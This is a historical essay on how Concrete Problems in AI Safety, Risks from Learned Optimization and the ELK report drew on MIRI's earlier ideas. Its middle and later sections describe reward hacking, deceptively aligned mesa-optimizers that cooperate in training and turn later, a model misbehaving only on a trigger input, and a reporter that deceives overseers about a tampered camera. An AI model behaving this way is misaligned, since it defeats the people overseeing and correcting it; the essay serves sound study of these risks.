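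Some people in the MIRI circle therefore had a chance to suggest ideas or corrections, though it's unclear from the acknowledgements what any of them contributed. The most specific credit goes to Greg Wayne of DeepMind. He suggested rewarding a robot for behaving in a way that lets an observer work out its goal, on the theory that actions with many side effects would make the goal harder to guess.

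### Problems that machine-learning researchers already had

Of the five problems, safe exploration most clearly came from earlier research. Amodei and his co-authors called it arguably the most studied problem in their paper and cited reviews from 2014 and 2015. Researchers had met it in practice with robot helicopters, which may crash while experimenting with their propellers before they have learned to fly. A common solution was to program the helicopter to gain height whenever it came too close to the ground.

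That works only if the designers know in advance what can go wrong, so researchers had also looked for general rules. In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel published an approach that allows only exploration the robot can undo, and they tried it on simulated Mars rovers. A rover may drive down a gentle slope if it can climb back up, but must stay out of a crater with steep sides. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited no work by MIRI or FHI in its discussion of safe exploration. Safe exploration would almost certainly have been on the list even if MIRI had never existed.

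The same is true of distributional shift, which statisticians had long studied. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed a correction that gives each training example *x* the weight *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀ is the distribution in training and *p*\* is the distribution in use. If 10% of the training recordings are noisy but 40% will be noisy in use, the correction makes each noisy recording count four times as much as before and each clean one two-thirds as much.

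The method has two weaknesses. If the training data contain hardly any noisy speech, a few recordings get enormous weights and the results become unreliable. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input never changes, which nobody can check without labelled data from the new setting. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was concerned with this assumption because, if it was wrong, a system could fail without anyone noticing. The paper preferred methods that could at least estimate how badly a model was doing, and Steinhardt had just written a paper on one with his supervisor, Percy Liang.

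*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* traced this subject through econometrics and statistics, and Amodei had seen the problem in his own speech systems. For counterfactual reasoning, which the paper listed among MIRI's interests, it cited work going back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 paper on agricultural experiments. Yudkowsky's remarks about context change may have made the problem seem more important to Amodei and Steinhardt, but neither man needed his help to find it. The paper does not mention Yudkowsky's own concern, that becoming superintelligent would itself change the conditions.

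Five years later, Schulman and Steinhardt wrote a new list with Hendrycks and Carlini, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). It divided the problems into four groups, which were robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Robustness appeared again, which fits the view that working researchers run into this problem whatever they think about superintelligence.

### Problems with roots in writing about AI risk

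Amodei and his co-authors acknowledged that less prior work existed on their other three problems. Scalable oversight came mainly from Christiano. Because proper checks take time and effort, the authors proposed "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", in which the system is judged on all its actions but sees its reward for only a few of them. They wrote in a footnote that this part "draws heavily" on an informal essay by one of them, which was on Christiano's blog.

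The tools that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested have a separate history. Machine-learning researchers had spent years trying to learn from small amounts of labelled data, and a 2014 paper had described robots that ask people for ratings only when the answer would be useful. In 1993, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a hierarchy of managers and workers inside a learning system. In such a system, the manager might learn from occasional human feedback and reward the workers more often.

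The idea of treating the expense of human feedback as a separate safety problem seems to have come from Christiano. Someone else writing about machine-learning accidents in 2016 would probably have mentioned the expense, but would have been less likely to list it separately, because most researchers saw it as a problem of cost. How much MIRI influenced Christiano in this depends on his longer history with the institute.

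Reward hacking has precursors on both sides. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" introduced it as a generalisation of wireheading, which suggests that its authors started from a concept in AI-risk writing and widened it. The paper cited five works on wireheading, none by Yudkowsky, though MIRI hosts one, a 2011 paper by Dewey, on its website. Another, by Mark Ring and Orseau, describes an agent with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it change what it perceives. A standard learning agent would use the box to make its rewards look high and would ignore the world outside.

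But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also used examples from outside this literature. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by varying them and keeping the best. It was supposed to evolve a circuit that kept time. Instead it produced a radio, which picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Other researchers had studied advertising software that shows popular advertisements in larger type, which gets them more clicks and makes them even more popular. Economists knew the general principle as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain.

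A list without MIRI's influence would therefore very probably have included reward hacking, perhaps under another name. It is less certain that it would have included an agent physically altering its reward, which sounds far-fetched unless one imagines agents much more capable than those of 2016. But Ring and Orseau had worked out a version of that problem, and Orseau did not belong to MIRI. The 2013 meeting makes it impossible to say that Amodei and Steinhardt reached the idea unaided. However, they rejected Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces when he described it and included a broader problem only after they had other evidence for it, so their agreement with him on this point counts for more than if they had believed him at once.

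Of the problems in the paper, negative side effects are the hardest to trace to a source. For the general problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites an informal discussion of "low impact agents" by Armstrong, a 2012 LessWrong post in which he asked readers for help with the mathematics. Everything else cited in that part of the paper concerns related questions or possible solutions. One measure it considers is "empowerment", which describes how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. Other researchers had used it to encourage robots to explore, and "Concrete Problems" considers whether penalising it would make a robot more cautious. The paper points out that this would not quite work, because an agent with a single button that can cut the power to a million homes has only two choices, and therefore only one bit of empowerment.

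Some computer scientists already knew of the problem. In 1994 Etzioni and Daniel Weld had discussed how to stop a planning program from doing harm in pursuit of its goal, and Amodei's group cited their paper elsewhere. Steinhardt had also told Muehlhauser that people who analyse programs are good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, but find it much harder to write requirements that match what people want. He said they knew about this difficulty but mostly avoided it because they saw no good way to approach it. Anyone trying to write a complete goal for a household robot would have met the same difficulty.

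"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that side effects had received little attention because existing agents and their environments were too simple and small for the problem to arise often. If so, machine-learning researchers would have noticed it eventually, as robots moved into homes and offices. But they had not yet described it in these general terms by 2016, and the one earlier discussion that the paper credits came from Armstrong, an FHI researcher, on Yudkowsky's forum. Of the five problems, this is the one most likely to have been missing from a list written that year if MIRI had not existed. Yudkowsky has since claimed low impact as his own idea, but the paper documents a connection to him only through Armstrong.

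## How Risks from Learned Optimization came to be written

*Risks from Learned Optimization* has much closer ties to MIRI than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does. Evan Hubinger had the idea for the paper while he was a MIRI intern, and Scott Garrabrant, one of its five authors, was a MIRI researcher. Yudkowsky had already written about the paper's central problem under another name, so its value as a counterexample depends on what it added to his work.

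### Summer 2018

Hubinger was an undergraduate at Harvey Mudd College until May 2019, a month before the paper came out. He says in his CV that he came up with the idea, organised a research group and began work on the paper during an internship at MIRI. The internship almost certainly took place in 2018. He dates it to May–August 2017, but he gives the same months for an engineering job at Google, and the CV lists no internship for the summer of 2018. CHAI (2018), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, also named him among MIRI's participants at a workshop for research interns in August 2018.

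MIRI also ran a summer fellows programme that year, and on 10 July everyone there spent the day writing up ideas they had been thinking about. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects 28 posts, including one each by Hubinger, Garrabrant, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse. Chris van Merwijk's name does not appear, but several people posted under pseudonyms.

Hubinger's own post was about type theory, a branch of mathematical logic. Two other posts were closer to the paper's subject. In one, Mikulik tried to clarify Christiano's argument about an idealised method of prediction that weighs every possible program, some of which might contain agents with their own goals. In the other, *Conditions under which misaligned subagents can (not) arise in classifiers* (2018), an anonymous participant argued that a program trained to sort things into categories is very unlikely to contain such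 an agent unless the task involves modelling how things interact over time. The writer thanked Garrabrant and Hubinger for discussing the ideas. A commenter objected that a goal and a search procedure are often easier to specify than a complete solution, so training might well find an agent. A year later, Hubinger's group made much the same argument as the commenter.

Nobody involved seems to have said explicitly that the paper began at the fellows programme, but at least four of the five authors took part in it, and two of them were already discussing the conditions under which training produces unwanted agents. The most likely history is that Hubinger had the idea at MIRI that summer and found some of his co-authors through the programme. The writing took longer. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository for the paper's source files to 12 February 2019, and van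 Merwijk submitted the first version on 5 June.

Garrabrant's part was smaller than the other authors', or at least different. *Risks from Learned Optimization* lists its first four authors, but not him, as equal contributors, and so does the version posted on LessWrong. He may have acted as a senior adviser, but neither version describes what he did. He certainly knew the subject, since he and Abram Demski, also of MIRI, had discussed "inner optimizers" in November 2018 in their series on embedded agency, which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

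It is unclear who employed van Merwijk, Mikulik and Skalse at the time, although MIRI supported the research. Hubinger's internship under Christiano at OpenAI ran from June to September 2019. It began as the paper was coming out, so the paper's ideas could not have come from it. Christiano could still have influenced the paper through his essays and his comments on drafts.

### From evolution to daemons

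The example of evolution had been familiar to Yudkowsky's readers for more than a decade. In essays from November 2007, he illustrated it with the taste for sugar and fat, which once helped people survive and now leads them to eat badly. He took the term "adaptation-executers" from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. It means creatures that act on such desires instead of pursuing reproduction itself. His contribution was to use the example as a warning about AI.

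Yudkowsky may not have been the first to draw that lesson. LessWrong's wiki entry on mesa-optimization mentions a similar idea that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised on SL4, an early-2000s mailing list about advanced AI. Yudkowsky had founded the list and posted to it constantly, so Dai's message doesn't show that anyone reached the idea independently of him.

The term "optimization daemon" comes from Arbital, a website on which Yudkowsky explained alignment concepts in the mid-2010s. There he imagined an AI that works hard on improving one of its own components until the component takes over, in pursuit of something that had once been correlated with the amount of available memory. He suggested that, as a precaution, designers could keep the optimization too weak to produce a daemon, or search only among programs too simple to contain one, such as small neural networks without feedback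 loops.

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote two posts about daemons in February 2017. In the first she asked whether they would be a problem even for an ideal agent, and in the second she argued that a maximally efficient agent would probably have something like an immune system against them. Taylor treated daemons as a threat to an agent that is already very capable, whereas Hubinger's group was concerned with the ordinary training of neural networks.

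Christiano came closer to that concern. He had written about agents inside an idealised predictor in 2016, and in 2018 he published a short essay asking whether minimal circuits, the smallest circuits that solve a given problem, are free of daemons. The links listed under *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* show that somebody had commented on the essay by 7 May, so it was public two months before the MIRI writing day. Christiano described deceptive alignment without using the term. He imagined searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and relying on it in future. The search might find a daemon that predicts well only because it has realised that bad predictors do not survive. When conditions change, the daemon may start making whatever predictions serve its own goals.

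Christiano's use of the word "daemon" suggests that he had read Yudkowsky on the subject or talked to people who had. But his question about circuits was new, and he approached it as a problem about learning algorithms.

When MIRI announced *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* in 2019, it said that the distinction between what people select a system for and what the system pursues "isn't new", and credited Yudkowsky's discussion of daemons and Christiano's essay "What failure looks like". In the paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues cite 35 works, of which Christiano wrote or co-wrote seven and Yudkowsky three. They thank 14 people by name, starting with Christiano and including several MIRI staff members but not Yudkowsky.

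### A definition that looks inside the system

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues described optimization daemons as "a framework that we believe is potentially misleading and hope to supplant". They explained that the term came from discussions about humans and evolution and therefore "carries anthropomorphic connotations". They stressed that a mesa-optimizer is the trained network itself when it carries out a search, and need not be a separate agent hidden in one part of the network.

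Risks from Learned Optimization also gave a stricter test for being an optimizer, requiring the system itself to search, guided by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. The example comes from a 2018 post by Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Hubinger. The test separates the mesa-objective, which the system uses in its search, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from its actions.

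On AXRP, Filan's podcast, Hubinger explained why this matters using the example of OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. He guessed that the programs were mostly collections of rules of thumb that training had selected because they led to wins, with no clear internal goal, even though an observer would say they were trying to win. A network that follows rules of thumb and a network that plans can behave identically in training but very differently in a new situation, so predicting the new behaviour requires knowing what is happening inside the network.

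The terms inner and outer alignment have a precursor outside MIRI. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind described a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward a system is trained on and the reward one would infer from its behaviour. Hubinger's group described inner misalignment as one cause of this gap. Risks from Learned Optimization therefore mostly defines existing ideas more clearly. Its stricter test for an optimizer did improve on Yudkowsky's account, though it also excludes many systems. Hubinger's group admitted they did not know whether a system has to search in order to have a coherent and dangerous goal, or whether searching is enough to give it one.

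### When training would produce an optimizer

The authors' analysis of when mesa-optimizers arise has the best claim to be new. They began with a simple model of where a training process should spend its effort. They measured effort in bits, following a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, where each bit cuts the remaining options in half. Suppose that training has *P* bits to spend and that the system will face *N* situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training can prepare responses in advance, in which case it has to divide its effort among all *N* situations. Or it can pay a one-off cost *f*(*x*) to find an algorithm that does *x* bits of searching for itself whenever it meets a situation. The effort applied to each situation is then

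(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and training should favour the value of *x* that makes this largest. At that value, one more bit of search would cost *N* more bits of training, and those *N* bits would otherwise have bought one bit of preparation in each situation.

As a made-up example, let *P* be 10,000 and suppose that finding the searcher uses up *x*² of it. With 10 situations, the best *x* is 5, and searching supplies only 5 of the roughly 1,000 bits applied to each. With 100 situations, the best *x* is 50, and searching supplies 50 of the 125 bits. With 200, it is best to use all of *P* to find the searcher. The pressure towards a system that works things out for itself therefore grows as the world becomes more varied. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and it doesn't show that any real training method would find such a system.

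They also argued that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a search procedure can be very compact. A general method for solving mazes takes much less space to write down than a complete list of turns through a long maze, so training might produce the general method even if it only ever used one maze. A penalty on running time should discourage search, because searching is slow. They therefore conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, citing Christiano's essay. Other features they thought would favour mesa-optimizers were memory, a larger model, and tasks that require predicting people, who are optimizers themselves.

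Some of this extends the precautions on Arbital, where Yudkowsky had already named weak optimisation and a restricted set of programs as safeguards. But a list of safeguards doesn't explain why training would favour an optimizer, or which design choices make one more or less likely. Hubinger's group tried to answer both questions for machine learning as people practised it, and their analysis was new. They ran no experiments and could not test whether it was right, partly because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and partly because nobody could reliably tell from a network's internals whether it was searching.

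### Ways of seeming aligned

A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if it does well on the training data but would not do so everywhere. The 2019 paper distinguishes several ways this can happen, which a cleaning robot can illustrate:

- In *side-effect alignment*, the robot wants to sweep as often as possible, and the floor gets clean as a by-product.
- In *instrumental alignment*, it wants dust in its bag and cleans the floor because the dust is there. It might also knock over a plant pot to get more.
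- In *approximate alignment*, it has learned roughly the right objective, but with errors, because the exact one is hard to represent.
- In *suboptimality alignment*, a mistake or limitation makes it behave well. A robot that wants to rid the world of matter may vacuum carefully because it believes that dust in the bag has ceased to exist.

Side-effect and instrumental alignment are both forms of proxy alignment, in which the system pursues a stand-in for the real objective. The taste for sugar, Yudkowsky's example, is also a proxy, so the authors did not discover proxy alignment. Their classification was new, though, and it has implications that are not obvious from the story about evolution. Suboptimality alignment, for example, implies that making a robot better informed can make it behave worse.

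Deceptive alignment has the longest history of these ideas. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which the paper cites, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win. Christiano's daemon of 2018 behaves similarly during training. The authors claimed only to offer what they thought was "the most detailed analysis yet" of the problem, and that seems fair. *Risks from Learned Optimization* sets out what a system would need to know and want for deception to serve its goals, and considers how further training would affect a deceptive system. It also contrasts deception with two ways a system could become robustly aligned. The system might adopt the training objective as its own goal, or its goal might point to its understanding of that objective, so that it pursues whatever the objective turns out to be.

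Risks from Learned Optimization stated specific conditions that critics could dispute. Filan found it least plausible that training would produce an objective extending beyond the next update. He reasoned that training scores a system on what has already happened, so it cannot reward the system for caring about what comes later. Hubinger replied on AXRP that an agent trained to collect red things would probably want any other red things it learned about, including those in later rounds, because training gives it no reason to exclude them. He called this argument "very hand-wavy" and the question wide open. Bostrom's description of the treacherous turn starts with an AI that already has long-term goals, so it does not raise this difficulty.

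In the interview, Hubinger credited Christiano with the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of an enormous number. A year later, Hubinger included the same basic argument among the five difficulties he offered Yudkowsky. This is evidence that people other than Yudkowsky were adding difficulties, but Christiano deserves at least part of the credit for this one.

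### Whether the paper was prompted

In June 2022, Hubinger argued that others had already published the core ideas of the lethalities list, and he cited the 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization" for many of them. One participant replied that the paper was great, but "my memory is that it was 'prompted' instead of 'written from scratch'". The participant imagined that Yudkowsky had read it and thought "someone made 'demons' palatable enough to publish", and had not felt he was learning anything new about alignment.

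If "prompted" means that somebody asked for the paper, the evidence is weak. The commenter was working from memory and did not say who had asked. Hubinger wrote in his CV, whose latest dated entries are from 2020, that the idea was his. People do give themselves credit in CVs, and a conversation at MIRI could have given him the idea without his remembering it. But his account is first-hand, and he wrote it before anyone had reason to argue about the point.

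If it means that somebody else had already pointed out the problem, the commenter was right. The paper's footnote cites earlier work on daemons, and MIRI's announcement named Yudkowsky first among those who had raised similar concerns. As point 41 is worded, this probably disqualifies the paper's treatment of the central problem, but not everything its authors built on it.

The remark about making demons palatable describes the new terminology well. The authors wanted to replace a word that had supernatural overtones, and they defined the replacement in terms that machine-learning researchers could use. But nothing on Arbital corresponds to the model of diverse environments or to suboptimality alignment, and the account of deceptive alignment owes at least as much to Christiano as to Yudkowsky. The commenter was also guessing at Yudkowsky's reaction. Even if Yudkowsky did learn nothing from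 the paper, he could have worked out the same things privately, which would not show that the authors got them from him.

It is harder to say whether anyone would have raised the central problem if Yudkowsky had never written about it. Machine-learning researchers were already building systems that learned to learn. In 2016 a group that included John Schulman trained a network on many tasks until it could learn a new one without further changes to its weights. The group presented this as a way to make reinforcement learning faster. Hubinger thought it was the closest existing research to what *Risks from Learned Optimization* described. Schulman had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared a few months earlier and does not mention that a trained system might acquire a different objective from the one its developers gave it. The relevant techniques therefore existed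 outside MIRI, but the people who first treated them as an alignment problem had mostly been reading Yudkowsky or Christiano.

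## How the eliciting latent knowledge report came to be written

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published the ELK report in December 2021, when none of them worked at MIRI. But Christiano had written papers with MIRI's researchers and had argued with them in public for years. All three also acknowledged that MIRI had worked on their central problem first. They clearly knew Yudkowsky's ideas, so the report's independence depends on what they added to those ideas and how they came to work on the problem.

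### Christiano's history with MIRI

Christiano was posting on LessWrong by December 2010, while he was an undergraduate. Two of his early posts were about AI systems that nobody can trust, a concern similar to that of the ELK report. In one, he suggested running such a system under homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting them, so that its operators would control all its output. In the other, he asked what useful answers people could safely get from such a system. Both posts had "Unfriendly AI", Yudkowsky's term, in their titles.

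His work with MIRI was mostly mathematical. In 2013 he, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a paper on how a system could reason about its own beliefs. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The paper used probabilities instead of truth. If the system gives a sentence φ a probability ℙ(φ) between *a* and *b*, it must also be certain that ℙ(φ) lies between *a* and *b*. For example, a system that gives a sentence a probability of 0.7 is certain that the figure lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or between any closer limits, but it cannot be certain that the figure is exactly 0.7, and this small imprecision is enough to avoid the paradox behind Tarski's result.

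Christiano and Yudkowsky also co-wrote, with others, a 2014 paper on programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. A year later Christiano wrote another paper with two MIRI researchers, Benja Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor. These papers show that he knew MIRI's people and methods well, but none of them is about getting a trained model to report what it knows.

Christiano stayed in the same circles after joining OpenAI. In 2021, Filan introduced him as a research associate at FHI, the Oxford centre with its own ties to MIRI. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that April, Christiano said he had left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment. Asked about his unusual beliefs, he said he spent time with many people open to weird ideas. He thought some of his views might have felt like secrets of his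 own if the people around him had been more normal. This makes it hard to tell which of his ideas were originally his.

In 2022 he wrote that he had been "hanging around MIRI for a long time" and suspected that he understood Yudkowsky's position better than almost anyone outside MIRI. He was arguing with MIRI's Nate Soares at the time, so he had a reason to stress how well informed he was, but the record supports his claim.

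### Where Christiano and MIRI disagreed

In 2018 Christiano offered a prize for evidence that his preferred approach to alignment, iterated amplification, would fail. The approach starts with a weak AI assistant. A person working with many copies of the assistant can do more than one copy can, so developers train a new assistant to do what the whole team does, then repeat this. Yudkowsky published his objections on 19 May that year. He doubted that many safe but limited parts would add up to a safe and powerful whole. He also doubted that training could produce a system that imitated people and did nothing else. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) lists both Christiano's offer and Yudkowsky's post in its references.

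Christiano described the wider disagreement in August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He guessed that alignment failures would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, a figure he admitted to making up, and said that everyone at MIRI would give a higher one. He thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers could solve the problem on paper in advance, and that MIRI would put that chance close to zero.

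The two sides also drew different conclusions from the mismatch between evolution and human goals. Christiano said he might well succeed in breeding a docile, friendly animal slightly smarter than a human. MIRI's researchers doubted that such an animal would stay friendly if it became radically more intelligent. Christiano did not see why it had to, because it would only need to help him breed the next, slightly smarter one.

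Christiano and MIRI disagreed about what would count as progress on some technical questions. Christiano was hopeful about adversarial training. He recognised that testers may be unable to produce the input that makes a model misbehave, but thought researchers might get round this. He said MIRI's answer was that such methods did not get at "the real essence of the problem". He asked where that notion came from, since he did not think there had been many plausible solutions whose failures could have revealed it.

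He also drew a different lesson from other people's lack of concern. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) reports that he did not think there was yet good evidence for confident pessimism. If he was right, people who were not worried in 2019 might still become worried as AI approached human-level intelligence.

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated again in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a published series that also included Soares, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. They argued mainly about whether AI would improve gradually or in a sudden leap. Some of these exchanges appeared only weeks before the ELK report, so Christiano was writing about a problem MIRI had studied at a time when he disagreed with MIRI about much else.

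### How Cotra and Xu came to the subject

Ajeya Cotra studied computer science at Berkeley, where she helped found a student group for effective altruism, and joined Open Philanthropy in 2016. Christiano advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and in March 2018 Cotra wrote an introduction to iterated amplification for his blog.

Cotra's own post of March 2021 described a problem close to ELK. She suggested that GPT-3, a language model trained on text from the internet, might have absorbed enough medical knowledge to give very good advice. But GPT-3 had learned to predict what people write, including their mistakes. She proposed that researchers work out how to get the best advice such a model could give, even when the people training it knew less than it did. MIRI published Yudkowsky's and Hubinger's comments on the post, so Cotra too had discussed closely related questions with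 MIRI in the year of the report.

In October 2020, Mark Xu published a long explanation on LessWrong of Christiano's argument about agents inside an idealised predictor, and said that very little of the post was original. The next month he examined whether ordinary training would produce deceptive alignment.

Cotra and Xu had therefore both worked through Christiano's ideas before writing the report with him, though these posts don't show who first interested either of them in AI risk. Xu had also studied at least one idea that Hubinger's group developed with MIRI's support. Cotra's and Xu's earlier work adds little to the evidence from Christiano's, whereas three authors with separate histories would have been more likely to include at least one who had reached the problem independently.

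### What the authors acknowledged

Christiano and colleagues thanked Buck Shlegeris, Jon Uesato, Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky for discussions and comments. Shlegeris had worked at MIRI, and Shulman had worked there when it was still the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky had called the 2013 meeting with Yudkowsky.

They also discussed the problem's name with people at MIRI. They had considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification", but decided that their focus was different enough to justify a new term, and that "eliciting latent knowledge" would mean more to machine-learning researchers. Hubinger's group had replaced the term "optimization daemon" partly for a similar reason.

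In an appendix on related work, Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote that anyone who thought ELK important should give "significant epistemic credit" to MIRI researchers, who had been interested in the problem long before they were. The three described their own main contribution as a more precise discussion of the problem, the possible approaches to it and why it seemed hard. ARC said much the same when it announced the report. A LessWrong reviewer thought people did not appreciate "how much this is an old problem" and praised the report's "excellent packaging".

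These acknowledgements are better evidence than the ones in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose authors had a reason to play down MIRI. But they only show that MIRI was first. An author may credit earlier work because she learned the idea from it, or because she found that work after having the idea herself.

### From ontological crises to the vault

The earliest account of the problem that the three authors knew of was *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which Peter de Blanc wrote at the Singularity Institute. An agent's ontology is the set of things its model of the world contains, and its goal may refer to those things. For example, programmers might treat carbon atoms as basic objects and tell an AI to arrange them into diamond. If the AI later adopts a model in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, its goal may no longer be well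 defined. De Blanc called this a crisis because the agent must resolve it before it can plan.

De Blanc suggested using bisimulation, which matches states in the new model with states in the old one that behave in the same way. The agent can then value each new state as much as the old state it matches. Christiano and colleagues argued that this could fail when somebody tampers with a sensor. In a person's model of the vault, the state that best predicts the thief's faked picture is "the diamond is safe", so the procedure would match the theft with that state. They added that de Blanc would probably not be surprised by this, since he had not claimed to have a solution for the worst case.

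Yudkowsky (2015) brought the diamond into this discussion in *Diamond maximizer*, where he asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that he chose diamond because its amount can be defined precisely, as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This avoids having to describe complicated human values, but the programmers still have to say what counts as a carbon atom in whatever model of the world the AI comes to use.

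The diamond in the ELK report is weak evidence of borrowing from MIRI, because it serves a different purpose there than in MIRI's work. The AI has to protect it, and no definition of a diamond is needed. A diamond is also an obvious choice of valuable object to put in a vault. The report's strawberry is better evidence. MIRI's researchers often used the example of asking an AI to copy a strawberry without doing much other damage, and an interviewer for AI Impacts raised it with Christiano in 2019. Two years later, the ELK report discussed an AI that makes a strawberry on a plate from scratch.

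*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* poses a different version of the problem, asking why the copy is there rather than whether it is really a strawberry. If it came from a strawberry plant, which grew from a seed, people can follow the explanation. If the AI assembled it by some unfamiliar process, the AI does not have to explain the process or settle what the object is, as long as it doesn't claim that the strawberry grew on a plant. This is what the report means by the "narrow" version of ontology identification, which requires honest answers only where the truth would be unambiguous to somebody who knew what had happened.

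De Blanc was concerned with an agent that replaces its own ontology, and the diamond maximizer was an imaginary program with almost unlimited computing power. Christiano, Cotra and Xu instead wrote about a model produced by ordinary training, and they required any solution to add little to the resources needed to train the model. They were also less confident that the inside of such a model would resemble a picture of the world at all.

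Some people outside MIRI had taken up the original problem by then. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argued that the problem was a collection of problems that differed in difficulty and called for different methods. The thesis used Arbital's name for the problem, so it isn't evidence of a separate discovery.

### An old counterexample and some new ones

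The closest precedent for the ELK report is another Arbital article by Yudkowsky, "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". In it, a system learns from labels that a person enters by pressing a button. The system could learn either to recognise what the person means or to predict which button they will press. Christiano and colleagues said this was essentially the same counterexample as their dishonest reporter. So Yudkowsky had already described the report's central difficulty.

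They disagreed with him about what made it hard. They thought Yudkowsky was mostly worried about mistakes in the labels, and they saw several promising ways to remove mistakes or tolerate a few. For example, developers could penalise an answer only when a person was confident that another was better. But even perfect labels would not distinguish between the two reporters. They therefore assumed perfect labels for most of the report, which let them study a difficulty that would remain even if somebody solved Yudkowsky's.

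Much of the report proposes ways to favour the honest reporter and explains how each might fail. One proposal is to prefer the simpler reporter, since a dishonest reporter needs a complete model of how people reason, while an honest one only needs to translate. But a larger AI may need a longer translation, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. As a made-up example, suppose that imitating a human takes a million parameters and translating a small AI's model takes 100,000, so the honest reporter is simpler. If an AI a hundred times larger needs a translation a hundred times longer, the honest reporter takes 10 million parameters and is no longer the simpler one.

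Another proposal is to reward reporters for using only the early stages of the AI's calculations. The AI presumably works out what happens to the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so an honest reporter could answer sooner. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a counterexample in which a robber disables the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has disabled the camera, it is certain people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain he will take it. A reporter that learns to answer as early as possible might therefore say "safe" before the theft.

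These counterexamples are specific arguments that the report does not attribute to MIRI, but its method has a precedent there. The report is written as a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker", who looks for a case in which it fails. *Ontology identification*, a version of the Arbital page hosted on LessWrong, also tries specific methods and suggests where they would fail. The ELK report compares its game to a methodology that Yudkowsky described in 2015. But theoretical computer scientists work in much the same way, especially in cryptography, where one researcher proposes a scheme and others try to break it. Christiano had a doctorate in learning theory and had written about cryptography and AI in 2010, so he probably did not need to learn this approach from Yudkowsky.

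### Christiano's own route to the problem

Christiano had also been approaching the problem through his work on supervision. In 2016 he published an essay on "informed oversight", the question of how a supervisor can know enough about an AI's work to judge it fairly. For example, an AI that writes stories could plagiarize one from an obscure book, and its supervisor would have to search a whole library to find out, even if she were much cleverer than the AI. The AI has information about its own work that the supervisor lacks and needs in order to score it correctly.

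MIRI included informed oversight in its 2016 research agenda on machine learning and credited Christiano, so MIRI and Christiano were taking ideas from each other. The same agenda contained one of the problems that "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" later listed as similar to its own.

Christiano returned to the subject in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. Asked what evidence might change his mind about the risks, he said he would want to see how often machine-learning systems acquired knowledge that simple supervisors lacked, and whether the systems then exploited it to produce bad outcomes. This is the danger in the vault example, which appeared in the report more than two years later. In May 2021 he published an essay about teaching models to answer questions honestly instead of predicting what people would answer, which is also the difference between the report's two reporters.

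The report by Christiano and colleagues includes a short account of how Christiano became interested in ontology identification. He first worried that training would produce a capable agent pursuing goals of its own. That led him to consider extracting what such an agent knows, so that people could use the knowledge without running the agent. He then realised that the agent's model of the world might not contain anything people could recognise, so they could have all its knowledge and still be unable to tell whether a plan was dangerous.

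If this account is right, Christiano took a different route to the problem, but that route may not have been fully independent. He started with a worry that he and people at MIRI had been discussing for years, and somebody who has already read about a problem is more likely to recognise it when his own work leads there. Without the Arbital pages, he might have taken longer to see that the mismatch between the two models was the main obstacle, but the essays on supervision suggest that he would have reached some version of the problem.

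### The exchange with Soares in 2022

Seven months after the ELK report came out, Soares published a post arguing that various alignment plans, including ARC's, missed the hard part of the problem. He expected a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly work far outside the conditions of its training. He compared ELK to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. An observer might decode the visual cortex and plan to correct the animals' appetites once they were clever enough to understand what evolution had selected them for. Then humans begin to accumulate knowledge through culture instead of genes, and the observer's methods stop working when they matter most.

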